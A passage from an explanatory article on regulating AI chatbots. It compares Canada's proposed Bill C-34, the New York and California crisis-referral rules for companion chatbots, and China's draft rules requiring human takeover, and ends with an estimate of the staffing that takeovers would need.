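The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* uses Tumbler Ridge to argue that Canada should regulate chatbots immediately, and that they carry many of the same risks as social media with even less transparency. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from the technology.

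The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Geist's objection is strongest against a law that makes companies scan more. But OpenAI already scans conversations and decides in private whom to report, so a law could regulate those decisions without adding any monitoring. It could, for example, require published criteria, outside audits and a record of how referrals turned out. Geist favours a law that would make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Under such a law, OpenAI's reviewers would still have had to decide for themselves what to do in June 2025, but others could have questioned the threshold for reporting before the shooting.

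### What the law requires

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which covers chatbots as well as social media. Chatbot operators would have to assess and reduce the risk of harmful content, accept complaints and publish safety plans. A new commission could audit and fine them. The Government of Canada's (2026) summary does not mention a duty to report users to the police.

Two American states require operators of some chatbots to respond to users in crisis. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of *AI companions*, chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the person to a crisis service. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has barred operators from running a companion chatbot without a published protocol for handling suicidal content. The protocol must include referring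 users to crisis services, and from July 2027 operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

Neither state requires a person to read the conversation, so software that recognises a message and displays a helpline number can be enough. The laws also don't cover chatbots used only for customer service, so the shop in the refund conversation would have had no duty under these laws to notice if the customer had written about suicide.

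China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. When a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This is the only one of these rules that requires a human reviewer to step in during the conversation.

Having people take over these conversations would also require a large staff. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 1.8 million people a week. If each takeover lasted 15 minutes, the service would need more than 11,000 people working full-time on takeovers, not counting false alarms.
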